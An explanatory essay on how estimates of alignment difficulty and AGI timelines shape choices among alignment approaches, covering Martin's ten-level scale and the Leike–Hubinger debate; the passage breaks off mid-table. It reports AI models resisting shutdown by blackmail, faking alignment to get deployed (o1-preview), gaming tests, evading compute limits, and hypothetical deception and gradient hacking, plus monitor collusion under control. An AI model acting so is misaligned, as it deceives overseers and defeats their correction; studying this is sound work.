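# How beliefs about alignment difficulty and AGI timelines shape researchers' choice of approach

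## The two beliefs and the approaches they are used to choose between

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or overseers intend. Alignment researchers, and AI safety researchers more widely, disagree about which kinds of research to pursue. They often defend their choices with estimates of how hard alignment will be and how soon developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

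Ana, an imaginary researcher, expects AGI in three years and thinks the methods companies already use to train chatbots are nearly enough to align it. She would work on those methods by looking for cases where a trained model still misbehaves, improving the feedback that shapes it, and testing the fixes on the newest models, since she expects AGI to be developed from them. Ben, another imaginary researcher, expects AGI in twenty years and thinks current methods cannot work, because they shape how a model behaves when observed but leave its goals unknown. He would spend years on theory, studying what it means for a system to have a goal and what sort of design could keep a goal stable, since he expects to have time to try again if his first attempt fails.

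If Ben expected AGI in three years, as Ana does, his theory would come too late. He would have to turn to safeguards that contain a misaligned system, or to political means of slowing development, even though his view of the difficulty had not changed.

### The main approaches

Companies make a chatbot by training a network on a vast amount of text and then adjusting it with feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Work on such methods improves a model's behaviour more or less at once, but the benefit carries over to AGI only if several assumptions hold. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a catalogue of the field, lists among them that language models might scale to AGI, that progress is generally smooth, that deceiving people at the first attempt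 will be hard for a model, and that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour.

Feedback is only as good as the judgement of whoever gives it, and people cannot easily judge work beyond their own ability. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on work that people cannot check unaided. In one such method, debate, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, to expose errors the judge would have missed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the plan of the AI company Google DeepMind, calls this area amplified oversight. The goal is feedback as good as a human overseer could give after understanding every reason behind the model's output. Such methods help if hard questions break down into ones that people can judge, if people judge those without systematic bias,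 and if good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. The AI systems that assist the overseer must also be trustworthy, which nobody has yet verified, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

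Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, as opposed to what it outputs. Researchers in its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to turn a network back into algorithms that a person can read. They hope this will provide a check that does not rely on the model's behaviour. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that if training methods go well, models will pass even very hard tests, so passing will not show whether a model is safe or only pretending to be. Interpretability can distinguish the two only if networks have an internal structure that people can understand, and if the tools keep working as models grow and catch what simpler tests miss. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues wrote that the field had not yet enabled checks of this kind. Bengio and colleagues report that by July 2026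 some developers were using interpretability to supplement their alignment tests and to monitor running models, but its advantage over simpler methods was still unclear.

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known form of misalignment so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice play a similar role. Anthropic planned to train traits such as deception into models too small to be dangerous and measure how the traits change with scale. Such work provides evidence about how likely a failure is and lets researchers test possible fixes. Arb Research describes experiments in which training models on one narrow antisocial task also led them to deceive and resist shutdown, though nobody had trained them to do either. If misalignment that arises by accident in a large model works differently from the kind researchers create deliberately,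 a fix for the deliberate kind may do nothing for the accidental kind.

Control assumes misalignment and uses safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the AI system is working against its overseers. It produces operating rules that let a company get useful work from a model it does not trust. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, with limited access, logging and constant monitoring. To test the safeguards, a red team (people who play the attacker) trains or prompts the model to try to cause a harmless stand-in for real damage, and the company sees how far it gets. Control helps only while the system is too weak to defeat the safeguards, and only if the AI monitors do not collude with the model they watch. Researchers have outlined a control-based safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), but *Comprehension Audits*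 notes that nobody has yet demonstrated one.

Foundational theory is mathematical or conceptual work on agency, goals and generalisation that does not depend on experiments with current models. Its best-known branch is agent foundations, whose researchers look for exact accounts of concepts such as optimisation and agency. They hope to learn what every aligned system needs, which designs are impossible, and eventually which designs would stay safe while reflecting on and changing themselves. To be useful, the work must be finished in time, and its mathematics must describe systems that companies build or can be persuaded to build. Shah and colleagues place agent foundations among the bets that "pay out over longer periods", outside their main plan but worth funding.

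Governance covers the laws, agreements, standards and company rules that affect how fast and how carefully companies develop AI. Much of it is what Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, calls "capability restraint", the ability to steer or halt development when safety requires it. The means range from one company's caution to limits on computing power and enforcement by states. Governance provides time and wider use of existing safety methods. It works if enough developers comply and someone can tell when the danger has grown too great. A single developer that races ahead can undo the restraint of the rest. Carlsmith treats a global halt as a temporary stage, from which people must still find a route to safe AI or decide to do without some of its benefits.

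Arb Research gives most technical agendas a "target case" (average, pessimistic or worst-case), which describes roughly how bad a situation the work is meant for. The labels are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and a reader reported that one entry listed titles matching no real publication. Arb labels ordinary training work "average" and both control and agent foundations "worst-case". Control is engineering that a company can apply to this year's models, while agent foundations is mathematics with no delivery date. A researcher who is sure of the worst case therefore still has to choose between them, and one obvious basis is how much time remains before AGI.

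### What difficulty is, and what it is not

Alignment difficulty means how much effort and how advanced a technique it takes to align systems powerful enough to matter. Anthropic thinks alignment could be anything from very easy to impossible, and other writers have drawn up finer scales. Some disagreement about difficulty comes from the word "alignment" itself. Bengio and colleagues define it as covering behaviour, goals and values, but note that current research deals only with behaviour, because scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's models have. A researcher who means behaviour can therefore call the problem nearly solved when another, who means goals and accepts all the same experimental results, calls it barely begun.

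The probability of catastrophe is a different quantity. Carlsmith separates the "problem profile", the technical facts that nature sets, from the "competence profile", the range of problems that our civilisation would manage to survive. The chance of failure depends on both. Written out, it is a sum over all the problems we might face:

P(failure) = Σ P(problem *i*) × P(failure, given problem *i*)

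To use invented numbers, suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. A careful civilisation fails 5% of the time if it is easy and 40% if it is hard, so its overall risk of failure is 22.5%. A careless one fails 20% and 90% of the time, so its overall risk is 55%. The risk more than doubles even though the belief about difficulty is the same in both cases.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives estimates with the same structure. He ranks scenarios by how much political will and company effort go into safety, and puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the best scenario and 75% in the one with almost no dedicated effort. These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody can check them. But they show that we can infer little about how hard someone thinks the technical problem is from their "probability of doom" alone. Someone who thinks alignment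 is fairly tractable may still give a high figure because they think AI companies are reckless.

The choice of approach also depends on how likely developers are to apply a solution once they have it. Bengio and colleagues state that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. On sexual abuse imagery, for instance, they judge the science comparatively mature and consider the main obstacles to be standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. Incidents with present systems provide little evidence of how hard it will be to align AGI, but they are good evidence that a method can exist and go unused. Researchers who expect available methods to keep going unused have a reason to work on incentives and rules, even if they think the technical part is easy.

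Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. It can be short or long whenever it starts, so AGI might arrive in forty years and be followed by a takeoff of months. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research, which would leave very little calendar time to react. They also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that capabilities do not leap ahead when computing power and research effort grow gradually. Both could be true if AI improved in many small steps within a few months. Developers could then still test their methods at each step, probably with AI doing part of the safety work, whereas a single leap would remove the chance to learn from weaker systems. A fast takeoff can leave a moderately hard problem unsolved because people run out of time to correct their mistakes.

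### Timelines

A timeline is a probability distribution over AGI arrival dates, and its median is often not the part that matters for a decision. Suppose two people both have a median of 2045, but one puts 3% on the next four years and the other puts 25%. Only the second has a strong reason to want safeguards ready soon. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) therefore asked the researchers it interviewed for a 60% or 90% confidence interval, with separate questions about the probability of catastrophe and the most useful research direction.

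A timeline forecast also needs a defined milestone. The interviewers specified AI that does roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person. Bengio and colleagues use "AGI" for AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans. Shah and colleagues plan for a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could meet Bengio and colleagues' definition but be far too expensive to meet the interviewers'. One person can consistently predict a different date for each milestone, and published forecasts of "AGI" are comparable only where their definitions agree.

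The milestone that matters for choosing research may be different from these three. A control researcher cares about the first model that can get around its monitors, and someone who hopes to hand alignment research over to AI cares about the first model that can do that research well.

### From the two beliefs to a choice of work

The reasoning that leads from these estimates to a research agenda has a common form:

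1. Aligning AGI will take techniques of a certain kind, and a certain amount of effort (difficulty).
2. AGI will arrive with certain probabilities over the coming years (time).
3. A given line of work would supply what is missing, would be ready before the date, and would find users. The researcher's effort would also do more good there than elsewhere (further premises).
4. So the researcher should do that work.

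Unusually, Shah and colleagues state what each of their background assumptions implies for their approach. They see no barrier that would stop AI at human level, and supervision gets harder as the gap in capability between system and overseer widens, so they use AI to help with oversight. They are highly uncertain about dates but find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030, so they want "anytime" methods, which a company can quickly add to how it already builds models. They assume that capabilities will grow continuously, so they expect to be able to test those methods along the way. If that assumption is wrong, much of the case for their approach fails, even if they are right about difficulty and dates.

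At the third step, people with identical estimates can still choose different approaches. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note on when to spend resources, distinguishes how likely a scenario is from its leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if the scenario turns out to be real. The same distinction applies to difficulty. A researcher might think there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy, and that her work would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points if it is easy and by 1 point if it is hard. The expected gain is then 0.08 points from the easy case and 0.2 from the hard one. She would therefore prepare for the hard case even though she considers it unlikely, and an observer who inferred from her job that she expects alignment to be hard would be wrong.

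Carlsmith accepts this way of counting but warns against carrying it too far. He argues that people who insist on provable safety may neglect duller measures that would have worked. He is also disturbed, though, by how many plans amount to accepting death if the problem turns out to be hard.

The choice of approach also depends on where a researcher works. Shah and colleagues defend their focus on quick methods as right for the main safety effort of a frontier AI company, which has the models and the engineers to use them. A mathematician outside such a company could agree with all their estimates and still do more good with theory than with quick methods.

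## Scales of alignment difficulty and the work each level calls for

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, set out a widely used scale of alignment difficulty in a Twitter thread. It has five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is an unsolved question in mathematics, roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Olah drew each view as a probability curve over these marks, so someone can think alignment is most likely a steam-engine problem and still give some probability to "impossible". The scale describes how hard the problem is, but a researcher choosing a project also needs to know which techniques would solve it.

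In March 2023 Anthropic divided the same range into three scenarios and described what it would do in each:

- In an optimistic scenario, existing methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are largely sufficient. (In Constitutional AI, a model gives much of the feedback, following written principles.) The main risks are then misuse, automation and shifts in power between countries, and Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers with them.
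- In an intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them. At the easier end it expects progress from refining methods like Constitutional AI, and at the harder end mechanistic interpretability seems its best bet.
- In a pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, or give it values. Anthropic would gather evidence of this and try to persuade the world's institutions to prevent such systems.

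The worst scenarios may look like the best ones until someone builds a very powerful system. Anthropic therefore says it will assume it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has enough evidence that it is not.

### Martin's ten levels

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) expanded Olah's scale by tying each level to a technique. If alignment is at level 4, the level 4 technique is enough to align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world's overall situation), but lower-level techniques are not. The last column of the table combines each level's technique with Martin's advice for easy, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios.

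| Level | Technique that is enough | Failure it answers | Work favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training ("alignment by default") | None: even superhuman systems follow the common-sense meaning of instructions | Preventing misuse and reckless objectives; handling economic and political effects |
| 2 | RLHF | Bad behaviour in edge cases that crude instructions miss | Careful human feedback across many situations |
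| 3 | Constitutional AI | Human feedback is too unclear and too sparse to cover the edge cases | AI feedback that simulates human judgement |
| | *Break: good behaviour under human feedback no longer shows alignment* | | |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | The model learns to please human raters on work they cannot check | Ways for AI systems to supervise better than unaided people can |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | People cannot devise good enough oversight alone | Using models aligned by earlier methods to improve oversight, with approaches such as debate |
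| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability | The model deceives even under perfect feedback on its behaviour | Tools that detect signs of deception inside the model |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems | The model hides its deception from those tools too | Provoking misalignment under containment to learn its causes |
| | *Break: a sudden jump in capability makes earlier experiments useless* | | |
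| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Misaligned behaviour appears too fast for anyone to respond | Theory of how models generalise what they learn |
| 9 | A new kind of AI | No change to deep learning makes it safe | Designs that abandon deep learning |
| 10 | None | Nobody can align a superintelligent system, even in principle | Proof of the danger, and a halt to development |

Levels 1 to 3 roughly match Anthropic's optimistic scenario, levels 4 to 7 the intermediate one and levels 8 to 10 the pessimistic one. If alignment is easy, Martin would put more resources into work on misuse and geopolitics, because people can still misuse an aligned system and misuse would make up more of the remaining risk. At the intermediate levels, he wants governance to give the leading projects time to apply slower methods. In pessimistic scenarios, he would test the newest models thoroughly, mainly to demonstrate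 the danger and build support for stopping.

Even the easy levels allow serious failures. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), a follow-up to Martin's post, gives the example of the AI Scientist, a system designed to do research on its own. It tried to get around limits on its computing time and to download software libraries without permission, because its objective rewarded finishing the research and ignored the resources used. It did not try to hide this, and its developers noticed. The follow-up compares such failures to bugs, which developers can fix with patches, incident reports and ordinary regulation as long as progress is slow enough for them to keep up.

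The level also depends on which system a developer wants to align. In 2023 Martin thought GPT-4 plausibly needed something between levels 2 and 3, which was about as far as companies had got in practice. He suggested its successor might need level 5. On this view, alignment researchers have to keep developing methods before the newest models need them.

### Why good behaviour stops being evidence after level 3

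Above level 3, Martin adopts the researcher Ajeya Cotra's assumption that if a model understands its situation and earns perfect marks from human raters, it has probably learned to predict what they will approve instead of learning the goal they intended.

If raters judge 95 of every 100 answers correctly, a model that always tells the truth scores 95, while one that works out what the raters believe and repeats it scores 100. Training strengthens whatever scores higher, so it favours the second model. Both models give the same answers to the 95 questions the raters judge correctly, so researchers can't tell them apart by their good behaviour on those questions.

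Martin's case for level 2 contains a reply to this argument. Networks may have a natural bias towards honesty, which would lead them to learn the simple honest rule even though it scores slightly lower. Whether someone places alignment below or above the break therefore depends largely on whether they think training favours the simpler rule or the higher-scoring one.

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* uses hypothetical systems to show how models could hide more as difficulty rises from level 4 to level 7. Helper, at level 4 or 5, answers accurately whenever someone could catch a lie. But when a user asks how a new economic policy will affect the budget deficit, which human experts cannot settle, Helper gives a false answer because the true one would displease the overseer. Events will eventually expose the lie, but Helper pursues only short-term reward. Better oversight could catch this behaviour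 by testing Helper in situations beyond its usual training.

Planner, at level 6, schedules work for a factory and has acquired a long-term goal of controlling more computers. It would not tell the lie that Helper told, because it expects people to find out. It produces excellent schedules, quietly studies the factory's network security and waits to act until it is certain of success. Overseers cannot detect this by testing its behaviour, even with a superhuman tester, so they have to look inside the model.

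In an example at level 7, a chess program has a hidden goal of keeping as many pawns as possible. Whenever training starts to make it more willing to sacrifice pawns, it deliberately plays a few bad moves elsewhere, and training corrects those instead. This is called gradient hacking because the system manipulates the process that adjusts it. According to the follow-up, Helper's kind of failure is the most likely of these and gradient hacking is the least likely.

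The follow-up, published in September 2024, had evidence for levels 4 and above only from staged tests. In one, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told OpenAI's o1-preview to put a given goal above everything else. In a scenario about urban development, the model reasoned that it should choose the strategy its testers wanted, so that they would deploy it and it could then pursue economic growth. The follow-up classes this as level 4 "or even higher". The long-term goal resembles level 6, but supervising the model's reasoning could have caught the behaviour, as at level 4. The test shows that a model can reason this way when prompted, but it provides little evidence of how often such reasoning would arise unprompted or survive the ordinary safeguards that the testers left out.

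### The sudden jump after level 7

At level 7, researchers can still contain a misaligned system and learn from it. Beyond that level, Martin assumes what Nate Soares calls a "sharp left turn", in which a system suddenly becomes much more aware of its strategic position and can consider a far wider range of plans. This lets it quickly learn to evade every attempt to align it.

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* illustrates this with a fictional company that spends years preventing deception and gradient hacking in systems up to human level. When the company applies the same methods to a more capable system, the system develops subtler gradient hacking in response and so passes every test. It reveals its real goal only once it can act outside the test environment. The methods worked on the earlier systems but fail on this one, and the company has no chance to try again.

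Level 8 calls for theory because, if weaker systems cannot serve as models for stronger ones, researchers have to understand how learning generalises before they build the system they are worried about.

If AI improves quickly but in small steps, Martin thinks developers could use each intermediate system to help oversee the next, so fast progress alone does not put alignment at level 8. A researcher who expects a takeoff of months can therefore still choose oversight research over theory, provided she expects those intermediate systems to exist.

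### What counts as aligning a system "well enough"

Martin defines difficulty by the complexity and effort needed to make an AI system conform to human values and expectations "well enough" to deal with the risks from unaligned AI. A technique can meet this standard if it works on systems of any capability, or if it works on a system powerful enough to reduce the remaining risk, for example by doing alignment research, strengthening computer security or exposing misaligned systems. Jan Leike and colleagues take the second view. They know of no technique that works at every level of capability, and think one good enough to align an automated alignment researcher is sufficient.

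Suppose scalable oversight is enough to align systems about as capable as a good human researcher, but much stronger systems also need interpretability. If a technique has to work at any capability, scalable oversight is insufficient and the problem is at level 6 or above. But suppose the systems it does align can automate interpretability research. In a comment under *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, its author describes such a case. The automated research produces a stronger aligned system, which then develops near-perfect cyber defence, rapid vaccines against engineered diseases and ways to unmask unaligned AI on the internet. The author rates this case at level 4 because people only had to align the first system themselves.

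How well scalable oversight works on any particular system is the same in both answers. The lower answer holds only if people can oversee a system strong enough to do the interpretability research and can tell whether that research is sound.

How capable the first system must be depends on what people need it to do. The follow-up's list of "high-impact tasks" ranges from better cyber defence to building self-replicating nanotechnology and managing much of an economy and its military through drones and robots. Someone who thinks only nanotechnology would make the world safe has to align a far more capable system than someone who thinks better cyber defence would be enough. The two could agree on how well every technique works and still choose different levels on the difficulty scale.

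The follow-up suggests judging difficulty by how large and complex the training feedback must be before a given type of AI behaves as intended on a given task. At low levels, human feedback is enough. Around levels 4 and 5, the feedback must include realistic simulations of deployment or superhuman-quality feedback from other AI systems, and from level 6 it must draw on the model's internal workings. By this measure, alignment is easy if small increases in the complexity of feedback keep much more capable systems aligned.

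Alignment difficulty also depends on the type of AI. Constitutional AI might be enough for a plain language model but fail on an equally capable agent trained mainly by reinforcement learning, so a difficulty level estimated for one design may not hold for the design that replaces it.

### How the same technique can help or do harm

Martin concludes that an insufficient technique at best diverts effort from better work and at worst advances capabilities while concealing misalignment. Such a technique can still make a model look aligned for a time. It may also make the model more useful, as RLHF does, which brings in money and speeds up work on capabilities.

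In a footnote he asks whether someone could model the trade-off. In a simple version, *p* is the probability that a technique is sufficient, *b* is how much further work on it reduces the risk of catastrophe if it is, and *h* is how much the work increases the risk if it is not. The work is worth doing when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

As an invented example, let *b* be 1 percentage point and *h* be 2. Someone who thinks the technique is 80% likely to be sufficient expects the work to reduce risk by 0.4 points, while someone who puts the chance at 50% expects it to increase risk by 0.5 points. They agree on what the work does at each level, but the first wants more of it and the second wants it to stop. This explains a complaint that Martin paraphrases as "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities."

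Anthropic, which sells models it trains with these methods, defends RLHF as real safety research because its later work on Constitutional AI, debate and automated red-teaming built on RLHF, and because more honest models can help with alignment research. It also hopes that companies will invest more in safety if safety work makes their products more valuable. If Anthropic is right, RLHF has some value even at levels where it is insufficient, and *h* is smaller than critics assume, or even negative.

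*How difficult is AI Alignment?* says that an insufficient technique can be worth developing if a better one depends on it, or if nobody else would develop it. Companies have commercial reasons to improve RLHF whatever safety researchers do, so the main reason for safety researchers to work on it is to make better techniques possible later. The follow-up predicts that the risk of false confidence grows with the level of difficulty. If alignment is easy, benchmark scores for truthfulness and refusal of dangerous requests are fairly good evidence of whether a method works. At high levels, even long, realistic simulations and interpretability probes could mislead researchers.

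It also predicts that the effort needed for progress will rise steeply, partly because researchers who cannot observe a failure have to study toy versions of it. It offers no measurements for this, and a commenter replied that automation could make the rise less steep. For example, Constitutional AI is more complex than RLHF but may be little harder to use, because it automates much of the work.

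### Whether the levels form a single line

The levels rank difficulty but don't measure how far apart the levels are. Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8, but nobody can say that level 8 is twice as hard as level 4, so averaging levels makes no sense. A researcher who is evenly split between levels 2 and 8 does not believe the difficulty is level 5, and the level 5 technique would be unnecessary at level 2 and inadequate at level 8.

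Martin ordered the techniques by how many failures he expected each to address, with later ones including and building on earlier ones. The order doesn't show how long each will take to develop. He allows that interpretability may be much easier to develop than scalable oversight, even though he places it higher.

In a comment on Martin's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the order of the early steps. He would reverse them, so that prompting a model works in harder worlds than RLHF does, and RLHF in harder worlds than Constitutional AI. He argued that human feedback directly selects for deceiving the people who give it, even in a system with no strategic awareness, while prompting involves no such selection. His example of this deception was a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

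Martin replied that either order can be right, depending on whether training produces deception by default. If it does, RLHF is worse than prompting. If it does not, careful feedback eliminates cases like the robot hand, and a model without RLHF would behave worse, sometimes lying openly. This is a significant concession, because it means a technique higher on the scale does not always include the benefits of a lower one. Martin also declined to call the hand deceptive, because it had no intention to mislead.

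Wentworth also thought contained experiments belonged just after the first three levels, because if researchers can safely test a dangerous system without it noticing, they can see whether it misbehaves and don't need oversight tools. Martin answered that level 7 is meant as science rather than a pass-or-fail test. Researchers would study misaligned systems to learn general rules about why misalignment arises, which they could apply to systems too powerful to test.

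Techniques for the harder levels may also fail to cover the easier ones. Nicholas Kross, another commenter, supposed that any technique sound enough to survive the sudden jump would also work on weaker systems. Martin thought this plausible for some techniques but not all. A method for giving a superintelligence all human values might be useless on a system too weak to represent them.

Several commenters noticed how much the scale depends on deception. Mateusz Bagiński described a future in which alignment methods seem to work, even on systems far beyond human level, until about 2100, when it gradually becomes clear that the systems' behavior has diverged from what people want. By then the systems resist correction, or the economy depends on them too heavily to remove them. This scenario involves no deception or sudden jump, but he would place it at level 8 or above.

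Martin placed it as low as level 2, because people would have plenty of warning and superhuman AI to help them notice the problem. The disagreement follows from the two meanings of "well enough". A method that ends in catastrophe in 2100 fails at some level of capability, but decades earlier it may have produced systems that could have made the world safe. Martin's answer also depends on how much warning people get, which is separate from the technique required.

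Stephen McAleese proposed two axes, one for how demanding the necessary tasks are and one for how complex the feedback must be. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* rejects this because opinions on the two tend to go together. People who expect alignment to be hard also expect more misaligned systems, and so think an aligned system would have to do more to counter them. But a correlation between opinions does not show that the two quantities are linked. A commenter pointed out that the necessary tasks may depend more on whether attack is easier than defence, for instance in biotechnology. The author agreed and added the spread of technology, rivalry between countries and who develops the AI, which the post had treated as fixed. Someone who thinks alignment is easy but attack is far easier than defence would be hard to place on a single scale.

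Joseph Bloom doubted that a scale based on solutions could clarify the problem. He compared it to sorting diseases by how hard they are to cure. Scrapes heal by themselves and infections need drugs, but cancers fall at many levels, and such a list would not help biologists who did not yet understand disease. Martin largely agreed. He had written the scale as an "unscientific" guide for people in governance and strategy, and likened Bloom's list to a poster in a military triage tent, which would be useful there even if doctors learned nothing from it. He still hoped to tie the levels to something measurable, such as how much correction a system needs beyond feedback on its behaviour. Until someone does that, a stated level is best read as shorthand for a prediction about which techniques will fail.

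### Counting the effort in person-years

Olah's marks refer to projects whose effort someone can at least try to count. Dearnaley (2026) did so in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, using rough estimates from AI models.

| Undertaking | Estimated person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 1700–1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903–1972 |
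| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far | the past 55 years |
| AI safety | 3,600–27,000 so far | since 2001 |

Dearnaley then asked how far each project had got after as much work as AI safety has already received. On the low estimate for AI safety, steam engines reached that point in about 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and physicists had worked out much of the theory of heat, but 75–88% of the work remained. On a middle estimate of 10,000 person-years, they reached it in the 1880s, when the job was close to done. Dearnaley thinks few alignment researchers would claim to be that far along, so he judges alignment harder than steam-engine safety. Rocketry had received the same effort by some point between 1945 and 1954, when the best rockets flew 200 miles and crashed. AI safety seems to him further along, so he thinks alignment is probably easier than Apollo.

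He guesses that the field has done 10–20% of the work. On his middle estimate, that implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, which falls between steam engines and Apollo.

The result depends heavily on that guess about progress, which nobody can check. The effort figures are also uncertain. Two of the AI-generated ranges for AI safety, 5,300–8,700 and 12,000–26,000, do not overlap, and Dearnaley found no clear reason for the difference. Boiler inspectors account for about two-thirds of the steam-engine total. Without their work, the total falls to between 2,600 and 9,500 person-years, which AI safety may already have passed. How alignment compares with the steam engine therefore depends partly on whether routine inspection counts as solving the problem.

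Dearnaley's optimism also assumes that superintelligent AI will be a language model or be able to consult one. Earlier researchers worried that nobody could write down human values in enough detail for a machine. Language models have learned a great deal about those values from text, which he thinks solves this problem. The harder problem of getting a system to pursue those values remains.

People also disagree about what the steam-engine mark means. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses it for a world where developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, and he expects them to succeed there. Michael Dickens replied in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) that people would probably still die in that world unless governments and developers start taking the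 risk of extinction more seriously. A commenter on Dickens's post took the mark to mean that current training and testing methods, or ones no harder to develop, will work all the way to superintelligence.

This dispute depends on when the work must be done as well as how much is needed. Steam engines were useful for a long time even though their boilers kept exploding, and engineers learned from the accidents. If a failure of superintelligent AI would be irreversible, the same amount of work would have to be done before the first failure.

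Beyond Apollo, the levels on the scale no longer measure effort. Dearnaley estimates that solving P versus NP would take perhaps 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total, far less than Apollo. The problem is hard because progress requires new ideas that few people are equipped to find, and money cannot easily increase their number. He doubts that alignment is like this, since safety in most fields comes from adding precautions and patching holes, but he cannot rule it out. If alignment required an effort the size of Apollo, he would want far more money and people for safety research. If it resembled P versus NP, he thinks the only rational course would be to enforce a pause before anyone builds AGI.

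## From a difficulty estimate to technical work

Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger both lead alignment teams at Anthropic and can see the same test results. In November 2025 Hubinger argued that alignment remains a hard problem. Two months later Leike agreed that nobody has solved it, but wrote that it "increasingly looks solvable". They largely agree about how today's models behave but disagree about how much we can infer from that behaviour about far more capable models. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, thinks we can infer very little.

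### Leike: simple fixes have worked so far

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. RL has become a much larger part of how companies shape a model after pre-training, its first training on text. Some researchers feared that large amounts of RL would produce models that pursue their own goals and deceive people to protect those goals. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike recalls early signs of this. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 and o3 deceived or lied, and most of the heavily trained models of that time would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo in 2025, which he says "didn't age well".

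His main evidence of improvement is automated auditing. An auditing model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model under test can prevent only by harming people. It tries to get that model to misbehave, and a separate model grades the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than the Claude models of May 2025, and Opus 4.5 (November) was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Other tests and users' impressions agreed with the audits.

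Agentic misalignment is harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative while working as an agent, such as blackmailing someone who plans to replace it. Anthropic's fixes were simple. It created some example behaviour for the model to imitate, some RL prompts, and some artificial data for the system that scores the model. Leike reports that the measured rate of this behaviour has been "essentially 0" since Sonnet 4.5.

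A model could also score well because it recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Anthropic found that one training dataset made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise evaluations, and removed the dataset. The resulting model recognised them less often and also misbehaved less. If its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test, it should have misbehaved more. This is reasonable evidence against the worry, but it comes from one company's models, and Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models. Anthropic also uses audit scores to decide what to fix, so its models may improve faster on audits than in actual use.

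On this evidence, the useful work is to find failures and train them away. Some people have drawn a stronger conclusion. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8% even if alignment makes no further progress, down from his earlier estimate of 40–50%.

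Garriga-Alonso's reasoning relies on developers being able to fail many times and learn from each failure. He thinks they can, because new models need so much capital and progress has been so smooth that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Someone who accepts all of Leike's measurements but expects one bad failure to be final has no reason to follow Garriga-Alonso out of the field.

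Leike thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what current models produce. Once people can no longer do this, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for a good answer, and made little progress. Their best guess is that reasoning does not help with the fuzzy tasks for which they have reliable answers, so methods that rely on reasoning cannot improve results on those tasks. He also points out that simple training could just as easily make Claude malicious.

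### Hubinger: the hard parts have not arrived

Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* begins by praising current models. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after full reflection over what a median human would want. He remains worried because the reasons for expecting alignment to be hard mostly concern situations that current models have not reached.

One reason is that it is hard to oversee a system smarter than its overseers. When a person can read a transcript and see what went wrong, developers can correct the model and check again. That still works today because, although transcripts may be so long that people need a model's help to read them, they contain nothing fundamentally beyond human understanding. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods have worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking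 down" once models are far beyond human level.

The other reason is that a model may behave well for the wrong reasons and then behave badly where nobody can check. At the start of 2024, Hubinger listed three ways this could become catastrophic and gave each a probability. The last column of the table matches these threats to his 2025 list of work. He makes the link himself for model organisms, and the other matches follow from the reasons he gives for each item.

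| Threat | Estimate, early 2024 | View in November 2025 | Work it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
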